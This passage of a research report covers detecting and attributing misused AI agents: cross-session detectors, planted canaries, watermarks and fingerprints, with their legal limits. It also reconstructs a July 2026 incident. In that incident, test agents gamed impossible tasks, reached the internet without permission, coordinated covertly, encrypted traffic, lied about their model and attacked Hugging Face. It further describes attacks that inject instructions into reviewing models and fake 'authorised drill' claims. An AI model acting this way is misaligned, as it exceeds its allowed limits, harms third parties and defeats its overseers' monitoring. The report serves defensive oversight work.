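| Magnet | 75.0% | 95.5% | 126 | 6 |

Looking across sessions clearly helped, since both methods that did so found over 60 percent more attacks. Magnet found only five more attacks than the method that selects 20 messages, a difference that could easily be chance. Adding harmless sessions made little difference to any detector in the paper's experiment, despite the claim in its introduction that they drown out the evidence when a detector keeps only a selection. But large numbers of repeated messages reduced the selection method's recall from 59 to 43 percent and Magnet's from 73 to 66 percent.

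The harmless scenarios came at least partly from WildChat, whose ordinary chats rarely contain any part of an attack, so the low number of false alarms is less impressive than it looks. Honest customers whose work resembles part of an attack would be a harder test.

Magnet works only within one user ID and detects only attacks whose components someone has listed in advance. In the invoice fraud, it would keep a separate list of components for each of the man's three accounts. An overseer who had already linked the accounts could merge the lists, but a false link would add a stranger's components to the man's.

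Merging can make honest customers look like an attacker when they share a reseller's account. Suppose an honest customer has a 10 percent chance of obtaining each of the five components for innocent reasons. The chance that one customer obtains three or more is about 0.9 percent. If 30 such customers share an account, there is a 96 percent chance for each component that at least one of them obtains it, and the account is almost certain to reach three. One honest customer who stays for years faces a similar risk, because Magnet never removes a component from the list. An overseer could let old components expire, but would then miss an attacker who collects them slowly.

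### Keeping a short memory of unusual messages

Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, presents a set of tests called CSTM-Bench for detectors that work across sessions. It covers 26 types of attack and sorts them by how the sessions combine. Some types fall under more than one heading:

- *Accumulate*: each session goes a little further than the one before.
- *Compose*: the sessions look unrelated and form an attack only together.
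- *Launder*: data passes through a harmless-looking step, such as a summary, that hides where it came from.
- *Inject on reader*: messages that look harmless separately become instructions to the reviewing model once someone joins the sessions into a single log.

The last type should worry anyone who builds a system for joining logs, because joining the logs creates the danger. Some scenarios also end with a message to the reviewer claiming that everything so far was an authorised drill. CSTM-Bench counts it as a miss if the detector withdraws its alarm in response, since the claim comes from the suspect and the detector can't check it.

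Each agent in the tests has one of seven roles, such as customer support or code review, with a written policy that defines what counts as a violation. The 54 scenarios consist of 26 attacks, 14 ordinary harmless sets of sessions and 14 harmless sets that resemble an attack. In one of the sets that resemble an attack, a long run of approvals ends with a request for one more approval.

Azarafrooz compared three detectors, all based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. One judges each session separately and flags the scenario if any session violates the policy. Another reads the full log of all sessions at once. The third reads only a memory of at most 50 entries.

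The memory selects messages by how unusual they are for the agent's role. A language model first writes examples of requests that comply with the policy, and the software turns them into lists of numbers with average μ and covariance Σ. A new message x gets the score

s(x) = ½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

which grows with its distance from the compliant examples. The software stores the message only if the score exceeds a threshold τ that 90 percent of those examples stay below, and gives it the weight s(x) − τ.

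If each message is represented by a single number instead of a list, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a message at 3 scores ½ × 3² = 4.5. If the examples follow a bell curve, the threshold τ is about 1.35, so the software stores the message with a weight of 4.5 − 1.35 = 3.15. A message at 1 scores 0.5, which is below the threshold, so the software ignores it. When the memory is full, the software merges two similar entries and adds their weights, so several mildly unusual messages about the same thing can become one entry with a large weight.

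Azarafrooz ran the detectors on the original attacks and on a reworded version. For the reworded version, another model rewrote sessions until the single-session judge no longer flagged them, where possible, but kept concrete details such as file paths and web addresses.

| Detector | Original attacks found, of 26 | Reworded attacks found, of 26 | False alarms, ordinary cases (of 14) | False alarms, hard cases (of 14) |
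|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Full log | 23 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| 50-entry memory | 25 | 19 | 0 | 3 |

The single-session judge found every original attack, so those attacks don't show that detection requires looking across sessions. It also raised false alarms, because a mistake in any one session is enough to flag a harmless scenario. The harmless scenarios averaged about 17 sessions, so an error rate of just 1.4 percent per session would produce about three false alarms in 14 scenarios.

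The full-log reader missed attacks that were visible in a single session, even though the log never took up more than 15 percent of the text the model could accept and nothing was cut off. A few suspicious requests apparently looked like routine work when mixed with dozens of routine ones. In the reworded version, both the single-session judge and the full-log reader often accepted claims that the work was authorised. The full-log reader still caught five of the 12 attacks that the single-session judge missed.

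The memory did best on the reworded attacks, but the comparison favours it. The attacks were reworded to get past the single-session judge, and nobody tried to get past the memory. The model that read the memory also had different instructions from the one that read the full log, which might explain part of the improvement. With only 26 attacks, the memory's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54 to 86 percent, and the full log's from 32 to 68 percent. Azarafrooz warns that the results only suggest which designs are promising.

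An overseer using the memory on a vendor's traffic would face two further obstacles. Each test scenario is a small set of sessions already grouped together, but the vendor would first have to find the related sessions among millions. The method also needs a narrow policy to compare messages against. A request for database passwords stands out when sent to a support agent, but almost no request is unusual for a general assistant that writes letters, invoices and code.

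### Similar requests, accumulated capability and stated intent

Each design relies mainly on a different kind of evidence. Brown and colleagues cluster requests by similarity, while Magnet uses what a customer has obtained. The CSTM-Bench detectors judge requests, which gives a good deal of weight to what people say they want. Isak and Dressman argue for keeping capability and intent as separate signals, because anyone can add an innocent explanation to a prompt, but disguising what the agent produced is harder.

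| Evidence | Most useful for | What it misses | Who it wrongly flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar requests | Many accounts doing nearly the same thing | Plans whose steps have little in common | Colleagues or students who share a task |
| Accumulated capability | Known harms with distinctive components | Harms nobody has listed, and components under accounts nobody has linked | Resellers, and customers who collect the components for separate reasons |
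| Stated intent | Separating a permitted job from a harmful one with the same steps | People who lie | Security testers and researchers who openly describe attacks |

Capability is probably the best basis for judgment when the components are rare. A customer who has a fake login page, an email that links to it and a place to host both has little innocent use for the set, unless a company hired them to test its staff. Capability is much weaker evidence in the invoice fraud, because every component is a normal office document. The overseer would need a detail that doesn't fit an honest business, such as invoices in a supplier's name that list a payment account the supplier doesn't own.

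An overseer has to consider intent, because some crimes differ from honest work only in their purpose. It is safest to treat a stated purpose as a claim to check. In the Cisco Talos logs, models often simply accepted that an actor had permission. A record of who authorised the job, kept outside the conversation, would let an overseer check whether a security tester has a contract. If the overseer can't check a claim, it shouldn't cancel out evidence from the agent's actions.

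An overseer can also use the three kinds of evidence in sequence. Similarity can link accounts that share no card or network, and a list of components can then show whether their combined work could make up an attack. However, if the overseer links two accounts because they asked for related parts of an attack, the fit between those parts is no longer independent evidence of a plan, because unrelated users selected this way would also appear to be working together.

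### When an ordinary request breaks a rule

Linked actions are sometimes harmful even though nobody intended harm. *Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (Ahad, Hossain et al., 2026) gives an example in which an employee asks for live customer figures that the board can read on personal devices. The orchestrator splits the request into three jobs: extract the records, convert them to the right format, and publish them to an outside service that updates automatically. Each job is routine, but together they send personal data outside the company without the data protection agreement that company rules require.

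The paper treats such requests as attacks by an insider, but the employee could just as well be careless or unaware of the rule. In 10 of 14 invented scenarios (71 percent), the orchestrator produced a plan that met the paper's definition of a successful attack. A model wrote these requests to produce violations, so the result doesn't measure how often real office requests break a rule.

Ahad and colleagues propose checking the whole plan against company policy before any agent starts. They report that a language model and a set of data-flow rules together caught all ten harmful plans, with no false alarms on eight harmless ones. But a plan counted as harmful only if that same language model had judged it unsafe, so catching all ten was guaranteed. The data-flow rules are better evidence, since they caught nine of the ten on their own. With only eight harmless plans, the actual false-alarm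 rate could still be around 30 percent.

They also claim to prove that no improvement in checking single steps could close the gap. The proof assumes that every step is safe by itself, but their own results cast doubt on that. A language model asked to look for violations in single steps found a violation in each of the 14 plans. A better check of each step might therefore catch some of these cases, though checking the whole plan is the more direct solution.

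Agents can also break a rule because a fact gets lost between them. Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, gave agents simulated customer checks at a bank, such as finding a company's hidden owner and comparing the name with a sanctions list. They counted how often an agent discovered an important fact that then disappeared from the summaries passed to the agent making the decision. In the cases where the fact had to pass through two handoffs, the results were:

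| Model | One agent | Fixed chain of agents | Orchestrator with sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 16 lost | 9 of 16 (56%) | 22 of 26 (85%) |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0 of 27 lost | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

A single agent has no handoffs in which to lose a fact, so its zeros are automatic. Losing the hidden owner's name meant that nobody screened the owner, and losing the fact that a customer merely shared a name with a politician led the bank to escalate the case needlessly. In both cases, the agent that made the wrong decision had never received the fact. An investigator can find where a fact was lost by comparing each agent's findings with the summary it passed on, if the log contains both.

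The difference between the models suggests that better models write better summaries. But the agents completed the task correctly and within the bank's rules in only 8 of 596 runs, so lost facts were far from their only problem.

Even when the facts are available, agents in a team may leave a problem to someone else. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked a single agent, and then a manager agent with eight coding agents, to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95 percent of cases for an average of at most $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 of them. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each costs an average of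 $1,445 per patient.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's software was about 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so a model's ability doesn't predict the size of the gap.

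Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished system and more likely to ignore or explain away problems they found. Srinivasan and colleagues call this *diffusion of responsibility*, after the tendency of people in a crowd to assume that someone else will act. Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The best results came from giving one agent authority over the safety of the whole system and having the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. An overseer could also check the result against those requirements.

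A plan pieced together from separate actions may be hard to judge without the original request. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested desktop-computer agents on 300 tasks with harmless instructions, where the harm came from something on the screen or from carrying out the task. Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm in 73.0 percent of tasks when it worked alone and in 92.7 percent as part of a multi-agent system. These rates are high partly because a task counted as harmful if any of three runs ended badly. When the researchers combined the separate jobs into one text, the model still could not work out what the user had originally wanted. An overseer should therefore try to obtain the orchestrator's instructions.

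When harm is unintended, the evidence that helps catch a hidden attacker can mislead the overseer. The user's stated purpose is innocent and true, and the steps have too little in common for a similarity search to connect them. The overseer can instead check the combined actions against the rule they might break, for example by asking whether personal data went to an outside service and whether anyone had approved the transfer. A company can run this check before its agents start, because an employee who means no harm has no reason to hide the plan.

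## Tracing an agent seen by a victim to the account behind it

An overseer who holds the logs can start from any session that looks wrong, but a victim has to start from what they received. In the invented invoice fraud, the wholesaler's clerk has a letter about a change of bank details, the address it came from and perhaps some network data. None of this shows which model wrote the letter or whose account it ran under. The vendor has the session and the account, but can't see where the letter went. If the clerk reports only that an agent sent her a fraudulent letter on Tuesday, thousands of sessions could match her report.

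The same split in the evidence delayed identification of OpenAI's agents in the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face. *Who Owns This Agent?*, by Chocron and colleagues, proposes getting around this split by planting a canary, a distinctive signal, in text the agent is about to read. An agent on a hosted model normally sends that text to the vendor before it can respond, so the signal appears in the vendor's log beside an account number.

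### From a planted signal to a list of accounts

The request comes from an *authority* acting for the victim, such as the police or a platform's abuse team. The protocol has four steps:

1. The authority works out what the agent reads and plants the canary there.
2. It notes when the agent read the canary, then sends the vendor a description of the canary and a narrow time window. The window allows for queues and for clocks that disagree.
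3. The vendor searches the inputs of every session that was active in the window. The search runs on the vendor's own systems, so the authority doesn't see other customers' text.
4. The vendor ranks the matching sessions and looks up their accounts. It can warn or suspend an account itself, or pass the result to the authority for further investigation or legal process.

The man in the invoice fraud used one session to answer a clerk's query. If the clerk, on police advice, had put a made-up order number in that query, the number would have appeared in the vendor's log under the man's second account when he pasted the query into his session. By searching the log for the number, the vendor could have identified that session and account for the police, then used record linkage to look for his other two accounts. Because he might have waited a day before pasting the query, the search would have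 to cover a longer period than for an agent that reads its own mail.

Planting a canary is easy when the agent accepts messages, as a chatbot or a phone agent does. If the agent chooses its own contacts, the authority has to predict where it will go next. For example, an agent working through a company's staff list will probably write to the next name on it. If the authority guesses wrong, the agent never reads the canary, and the authority misses a link but doesn't make a false one.

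Victims often discover a fraud after the agent has gone. The authority may still be able to trace the agent using text it has already read, because any long passage can serve as a canary if no other session in the time window contained it.

### Canaries in exact words and in meaning

A *lexical canary* is an exact piece of text, such as a reference code or an unusual filename, that the vendor can find with an ordinary text search. In tests without deliberate filtering, Chocron and colleagues recovered every code they had planted in conversations and hacking exercises.

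Software that cleans up or summarises web pages can remove a code before the model reads it. One filter that stripped tracking identifiers let through 90 percent of the codes in filenames but only 24 percent of those in hidden page tags. An authority should therefore put the code in something the agent needs for its task.

An operator who rewords all incoming text can destroy an exact code without knowing it was there. A *semantic canary* is harder to remove because it is part of the text's meaning or style, such as a caller's mood or the purpose of a web page. The vendor detects it with a classifier, a program trained to recognise that property.

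Many callers are angry, so a single property like this can't identify anyone. The authority instead lists suitable properties, picks k of them at random and works them into the text. It tells only the vendor which ones it picked. The vendor counts a session as a match if it detects at least m of the k properties.

Suppose the authority plants five properties. The classifier detects each one 90 percent of the time where it was planted, and in 20 percent of unrelated sessions. If the detections are independent, the results depend on m as follows:

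| Properties required (m) | Chance of finding the right session | Chance that an unrelated session matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.999% | 67% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 26% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 0.7% |
| 5 of 5 | 59.0% | 0.03% |

Choosing the properties at random also makes the canary harder to filter out. An operator may know the full list of properties, but a list of 30 allows 142,506 different sets of five. If the operator's software rejected every text that contained enough properties from the full list, it would also reject many ordinary texts. In one test, it would have rejected 84 percent of unmarked conversations.

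Chocron and colleagues built the list by having a language model suggest properties, then checking how often each occurred in 500 ordinary texts. They dropped very rare properties, which an operator might notice, and very common ones, which would narrow the search too little.

### Three tests of the protocol

The conversation test used 12-turn chats that a small language model had written, with canaries in the human side. The web test used real pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. For the cyber test, an agent tried to break into 15 practice websites whose pages carried the canaries. With five planted properties, the results were:

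| Setting | Properties required | Marked sessions or pages found | Unmarked ones wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversation | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Cyber | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

The false-positive rates matter more than the recovery rates, which are similar, because a vendor has far more harmless sessions than harmful ones. Requiring all five properties on the web would cut the false-positive rate to 2.0 percent but lower recovery to 86.3 percent.

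The cyber figures are the least certain. The recovery rate is based on only 28 sessions, 27 of them successful, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as 82 percent. The false-positive rate comes from 150 sessions on the same 15 websites. In both the web and cyber tests, the marked texts were longer than the unmarked ones. Longer texts give a classifier more chances to detect something, which may have made the method look better than it is. The conversation test had about 180,000 unmarked chats, but one small model wrote them all, and real customers probably write in more varied ways.

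Chocron and colleagues also tested operators who try to remove the canaries. General rewording hardly affected the web results and lowered recovery in conversations to 83.1 percent. Rewriting aimed at the listed properties lowered it to 19.2 percent. Planting nine properties instead of five raised recovery to 47 percent when the vendor required four of them and 92 percent when it required two, but a lower requirement also matches more innocent sessions.

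The rewriting also has a drawback for the operator. In one conversation test, it removed 28 percent of the names and 27 percent of the numbers. A fraudster whose agent loses that many figures from a client's emails will have trouble posing as a supplier.

### How long the shortlist would be

Suppose 100,000 sessions are active in the time window and one of them is the agent's. At the settings in the table above, the vendor would wrongly match about 1,500 conversations, or 10,600 sessions if they resembled the web test. A stricter setting for conversations, with six of nine properties required, had a false-positive rate of 0.2 percent and found 79.0 percent of marked conversations. That still gives

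100,000 × 0.002 = 200 innocent sessions.

The right session has a 79 percent chance of being on the list, so an average entry has about a 0.4 percent chance of being the right one. Ranking the entries might help, but the tests measured only whether the right session passed the threshold, not how high it ranked.

The authority can shorten the list by planting a new random set of properties and keeping only the sessions that match both times. If the errors are independent, 200 × 0.002 = 0.4 innocent sessions remain on average. But the chance that the right session matches both times is 0.79 × 0.79 = 62 percent. With 200 sessions left to check, the vendor could use a looser setting the second time. At 96.4 percent recovery and 1.5 percent false positives, about three innocent sessions would remain, and the chance of keeping the right one would rise to 76 percent.

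The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because a long, varied session is more likely to match any set of properties. Suppose 1,000 of the sessions are long and varied and each has a one in ten chance of matching a search, while the other 99,000 each have a one in 1,000 chance. The first search again returns about 200 innocent sessions, but a second strict search leaves about ten of them, instead of the 0.4 expected if the errors were independent.

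If the agent has started a new session by the second search, the vendor has to compare accounts, and large customers are likely to appear on both lists by chance. An account with 1,000 sessions in each window has an 86 percent chance of at least one false match per search, and about a 75 percent chance of appearing on both lists. The vendor would need to correct for account size to avoid repeatedly suspecting its biggest customers.

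An exact code avoids most of this, since a long random string is very unlikely to turn up elsewhere. An authority should probably plant a code and semantic canaries together. If the vendor finds the code, it may not need the longer list.

### What watermarks and fingerprints can add

A *watermark* is a hidden pattern that a vendor puts into its model's output by slightly favouring certain words. Anyone with the secret key can test a text for the pattern. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) describes attribution to a vendor as distinguishing the vendor's text from text produced in any other way. If every customer gets the same watermark, finding it in the clerk's letter would identify the vendor but not the account.

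Some newer watermarks can carry a message, which *SAEMark* (2025) suggests could be a user identifier. Numbering a million accounts takes 20 bits. A vendor that embedded those bits could trace the clerk's letter without anyone planting a canary. However, *XMark* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing methods become much less accurate on short texts. Its own method does better, but many of an agent's actions, such as a payment or a request to a website, contain hardly any text to mark.

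A vendor could also give each user a separate watermark key. *Token-Level Attribution of Multi-Mode LLM Watermarks* (2026) warns that testing many keys at once increases the chance of a false result. If each of a million wrong keys has a one-in-a-million chance of matching, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one does. Rewording the text can damage the watermark. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* (2025) advises against using a watermark as the only evidence in high-stakes cases.

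A *fingerprint* identifies a model from the way it behaves. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built decoy services that offered attacking agents fake credentials. To get them, an agent had to state which model it used and, in some of the decoys, write texts such as a change report. By combining the stated name with the writing style, the researchers correctly identified which of 15 models the agent used in 90 to 92 percent of runs. They also correctly identified which of four harnesses it used in 92 percent of runs, from details such as how long the harness waited for a reply.

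Agents often gave false names, usually those of older models. One agent running Grok 4.6 introduced itself as GPT-4o and gave 41 different names during the attack, not counting variant spellings. An investigator who believed the first name given would have misidentified the model in 24 percent of runs. Pasquini and colleagues reduced this to 11 percent by ignoring names that agents commonly borrow. The names become useless if an operator tells the agent to lie, but its writing still provides some evidence.

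Knowing which model an agent runs on doesn't identify the account behind it, because thousands of customers may use that model. If the model is open, knowing it doesn't identify the vendor either, since many companies can host it. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) also points out that evidence for a model's family doesn't prove which version or service was used. However, some agents in the decoy tests named the service that routed their requests, which may be the company that holds the account.

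### What the search depends on

The protocol works only if a vendor hosts the model and still has the text, or a classifier input derived from it, when the request arrives. Metadata alone would not contain the canary.

An authority also has to trust the vendor's answer, since a vendor that wants to protect a large customer could falsely report that it found nothing. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a format for signed records of what an agent did. Signed records would make later changes detectable but wouldn't prove that the vendor had searched every record. The authority could test the vendor by running its own agent, planting a canary for it, and checking that the vendor's search finds the agent's account.

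Even an honest vendor can identify only the account that made the model call, and the caller may have been using a stolen key. If the account belongs to a reseller, the reseller has to search its own logs to find the customer.

### Who should be allowed to ask

A search like this could also help a government find a critic or a company find a whistleblower. Chocron and colleagues would allow only authorised parties to make requests, and would have vendors authenticate, record and cap the number of requests. Those parties would include platforms and infrastructure companies, making the group much broader than the one that can currently obtain customers' data through legal process.

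OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) requires American government authorities to get a warrant before the company hands over a user's prompts or replies. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) argues that federal law requires one too. OpenAI also asks for enough information to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue", but an authority with a canary doesn't know the account and is asking OpenAI to identify it.

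There is a precedent for such a request. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes an American investigation into child abuse websites, whose administrator told an undercover agent about prompts he had given ChatGPT and the replies he got. The government obtained a warrant for data on whoever had entered those prompts, and OpenAI apparently complied. Pfefferkorn considers the request properly limited because the prompts and replies were so specific that a false match was very unlikely. A search for a random order number would be similarly unlikely to produce a false match.

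A search for semantic canaries is closer to a *reverse warrant*, in which police ask a company to identify everyone who fits a description. Google resisted one that sought the identities of hundreds of people who had searched for the two main American parties' offices before someone planted pipe bombs there. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google's Secret Warrant Fight Over DOJ Pipe Bomb Probe Revealed* (2026), Google called it "grossly overbroad". A shortlist with 200 innocent customers could face the same objection.

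In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided in June 2026, police had asked Google which phones were near a bank robbery. The US Supreme Court ruled that obtaining this location data was a search under the Constitution, but did not decide whether the warrant was valid (NC Criminal Law, *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search*, 2026). Google had narrowed the results in stages before giving police three names, and one justice objected that no judge had supervised this process. Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, expect the ruling's reasoning to help users who challenge demands for their chats, though the case concerned only location data.

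The safest arrangement would be for the vendor to keep the shortlist to itself, run a second search, and disclose a name only after a judge has reviewed the evidence against that account. The authority would also need to keep the operator from finding out in the meantime. OpenAI normally notifies users before it discloses their data to a government, so the authority might need a court order to delay that notice.

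Private victims have fewer options. OpenAI (2026) tells people seeking data for a civil lawsuit to identify the account, for example by email address, and warns that a name, phone number or internet address may not be enough. The wholesaler would do better to report the fraud to the police or the vendor's abuse team.

Vendors would also have to handle many more accounts than they do now. Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* lists 22 requests for content or account details in the second half of 2025, covering at most 63 accounts. A single canary search could produce three times as many candidate accounts. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 766 such requests in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI probably couldn't review 200 candidates for each one by hand.

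### When several vendors are involved

If the authority doesn't know which vendor hosts the agent, it has to ask several. Searching 100,000 active sessions at each of five vendors would produce about 1,000 false matches at the 0.2 percent rate. Each additional vendor also learns about the investigation. A fingerprint could shorten the list of vendors, and the authority could send an exact code to all of them before asking anyone to run a semantic search.

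The vendors may also be in different countries. Even within one company, the rules depend on where the user lives. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary serves customers in most of Europe and requires foreign police to go through Irish legal channels. A vendor might delete the session before the legal request arrives, unless the authority first gets it to preserve the data. On a valid request, OpenAI's American company will preserve data for up to 90 days, and may extend that once by up to another 90.

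An agent that uses several models may send the canary to only one of them. The vendor whose model reads incoming messages would find it, but the vendor whose model plans the fraud might not. If the agent passes the clerk's query from one model to another, the same order number will appear in both vendors' logs and link two accounts that may share no card, network address or customer name.

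## Reconstructing the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its investigators soon had a log of more than 17,000 of the agents' actions but could not tell whose agents they were. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it didn't even know whether the agents ran on a hosted model or an open one.

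The agents were OpenAI's and were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a given weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, so they looked for ways to cheat. They found each other, and some then attacked Hugging Face, though no person had told them to.

Attribution should have been easy in this case because OpenAI was both the vendor and the operator, had kept the agents' transcripts, and cooperated. Even so, OpenAI and Hugging Face took until 20 July to discover that they were investigating the same incident.

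### Timeline

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both published on 26 August. Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, wrote the second report with one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Times are in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
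| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run and the message board, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken administrator control of a shared service. They take it offline and preserve its storage |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 9 July, 02:28 | Earliest action that Hugging Face later recovers |
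| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain data from Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks the agents out. The last recovered action is at 14:14 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, which it has also reported to law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems. Responders begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
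| 20 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about stolen credentials, and the companies find the connection |
| 21 July | OpenAI states publicly that its models were responsible |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical timeline |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

Hugging Face says only that it detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which points to Monday 13 July. Its software uses a language model to sort security alerts, and a combination of signals revealed the intrusion. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend may have slowed the company down.

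The sources disagree on some dates and times. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, lists OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face under 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August. Time zones could explain why this date differs from other accounts. OpenAI dates the first message on the new board to 16:01 on 8 July, but METR puts it at about 23:00. According to METR, the agent that started the board had learned seven hours earlier that it could create entries there, so OpenAI may have counted a test entry as the first message.

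The two companies' accounts also differ by six hours at the start of the attack. The earliest action Hugging Face recovered from an outside machine is from 02:28 on 9 July, but OpenAI says agents first ran code on that machine at 08:30. The recovered actions include ordinary test submissions, which might account for those before 08:30. Gaps like these could cause an investigator who searches a vendor's logs within a narrow time window to miss relevant activity, though they don't affect who was responsible.

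### How Hugging Face recovered 17,600 actions

The agents ran much of the attack from a machine that a customer of Modal, a cloud provider, had rented. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from this machine. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's account of the reconstruction. Investigators matched the log entries to commands and test submissions, then compared them with Hugging Face's records from its data-processing machines and API. They grouped about 17,600 actions into about 6,280 clusters.

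The comparison gave investigators a second record of the same events, which mattered because the agents had full control of the rented machine. The agents had also encrypted much of what they sent and split it into pieces. Investigators first tried to analyse this material with commercial models, but safety filters blocked the attack commands it contained. They then deciphered most of it with help from open models, mainly GLM-5.2.

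The total is a minimum, because Hugging Face counted only the actions it could recover. It also includes preparation. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 4,914 of them, or 28 percent, took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents obtained anything from Hugging Face's production systems.

In its timeline, Hugging Face calls the intruder "the agent", but METR counted about 700 agents in the attack. A victim's logs can apparently show that actions were part of the same attack without showing how many agents carried them out.

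### What each set of records contained

| Records | What they contained | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's platform logs | Requests and commands that reached its systems | The agents' instructions, their reasoning and the name of their operator |
| Logs from the rented machine | Commands behind the attack, many of them encrypted | An unknown share of the actions, and the model behind them |
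| OpenAI's transcripts | Each agent's task, reasoning and tool calls | Some stretches lost when software reset an agent's environment and, in METR's copies, the times of individual actions |
| Storage behind the message board | Messages and files the agents exchanged | Proof of who wrote each message |
| Files the agents left with a storage company | Stolen credentials and attack material | Any sign that Hugging Face already knew about the theft |

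Hugging Face may have had an early clue to the operator. METR found that on 10 July, Hugging Face's systems rejected some of the agents' requests as automated because they came from an OpenAI server. But OpenAI is a Hugging Face customer, so traffic from its servers would not have looked strange, and much of the later attack came through the rented machine.

### The evidence that joined the two investigations

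OpenAI found the connection while investigating a 19 July alert triggered by agents' activity in its own research systems. OpenAI says this activity did not contribute to the break-in at Hugging Face. Investigators followed it to a customer account at a storage company, which the report calls Organization 1. Agents had been using the account to store files.

OpenAI preserved the files before removing them from public view, and on 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among them. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, the company said it had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response. It had also found the same Organization 1 account and the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server, which supplied software packages to the agents.

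The three matches differ in strength. The agents had found the password for the Organization 1 account and a number of Hugging Face credentials in public places, where another attacker could also have found them. OpenAI concluded from the credentials only that the two incidents were possibly the same. An unrelated attacker is much less likely to have used OpenAI's internal server, so the hostname probably has the largest match weight. The three matches together are unlikely to be a coincidence, and OpenAI's transcripts, which show agents carrying out the attack, rule that out.

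The discovery still depended on luck. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone after 13 July, there might have been no alert. If responders had simply deleted the stored files, they would have lost the credentials that prompted the call.

Identifying the operator didn't settle who should be held responsible for the harm. Schneier asked why nobody was prosecuting OpenAI under the main US computer crime law, and compared the case to the Morris worm, an experiment that escaped onto the early internet.

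### How METR traced messages to their authors

The METR team spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. By the end it had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board, on which about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The board was a part of Artifactory where agents could create folders, and they wrote messages as folder names. They split longer files into hundreds or thousands of pieces, so the copy had 1.2 million entries.

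Agents chose their own handles and could use one another's. METR was at first unsure whether a handle always referred to the same agent. On 13 July an agent accidentally posted under another's name, and some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages, less than 1 percent of the total, so signatures were little help to investigators.

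METR instead looked for each message in the transcripts. How well this worked depended on how OpenAI had selected the transcripts. OpenAI first searched for terms connected with known steps of the intrusion, which produced about 285 transcripts. Of about 300 messages clearly about the attack, OpenAI could trace only a quarter to an agent in that set. It then searched for every transcript that mentioned the message board's location, which produced 1,196. METR drew 100 messages at random and found the exact action that wrote 93 of them and a likely author for six more.

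Following the agents' shared channel therefore found nearly all of the activity, most of which the search for suspicious steps had missed. METR concludes that its transcripts cover the agents behind "well over 95%" of relevant activity on the board. That is slightly too strong, because 99 out of 100 is also compatible with a true share of about 95 percent. The test also doesn't account for agents that attacked Hugging Face without using the board.

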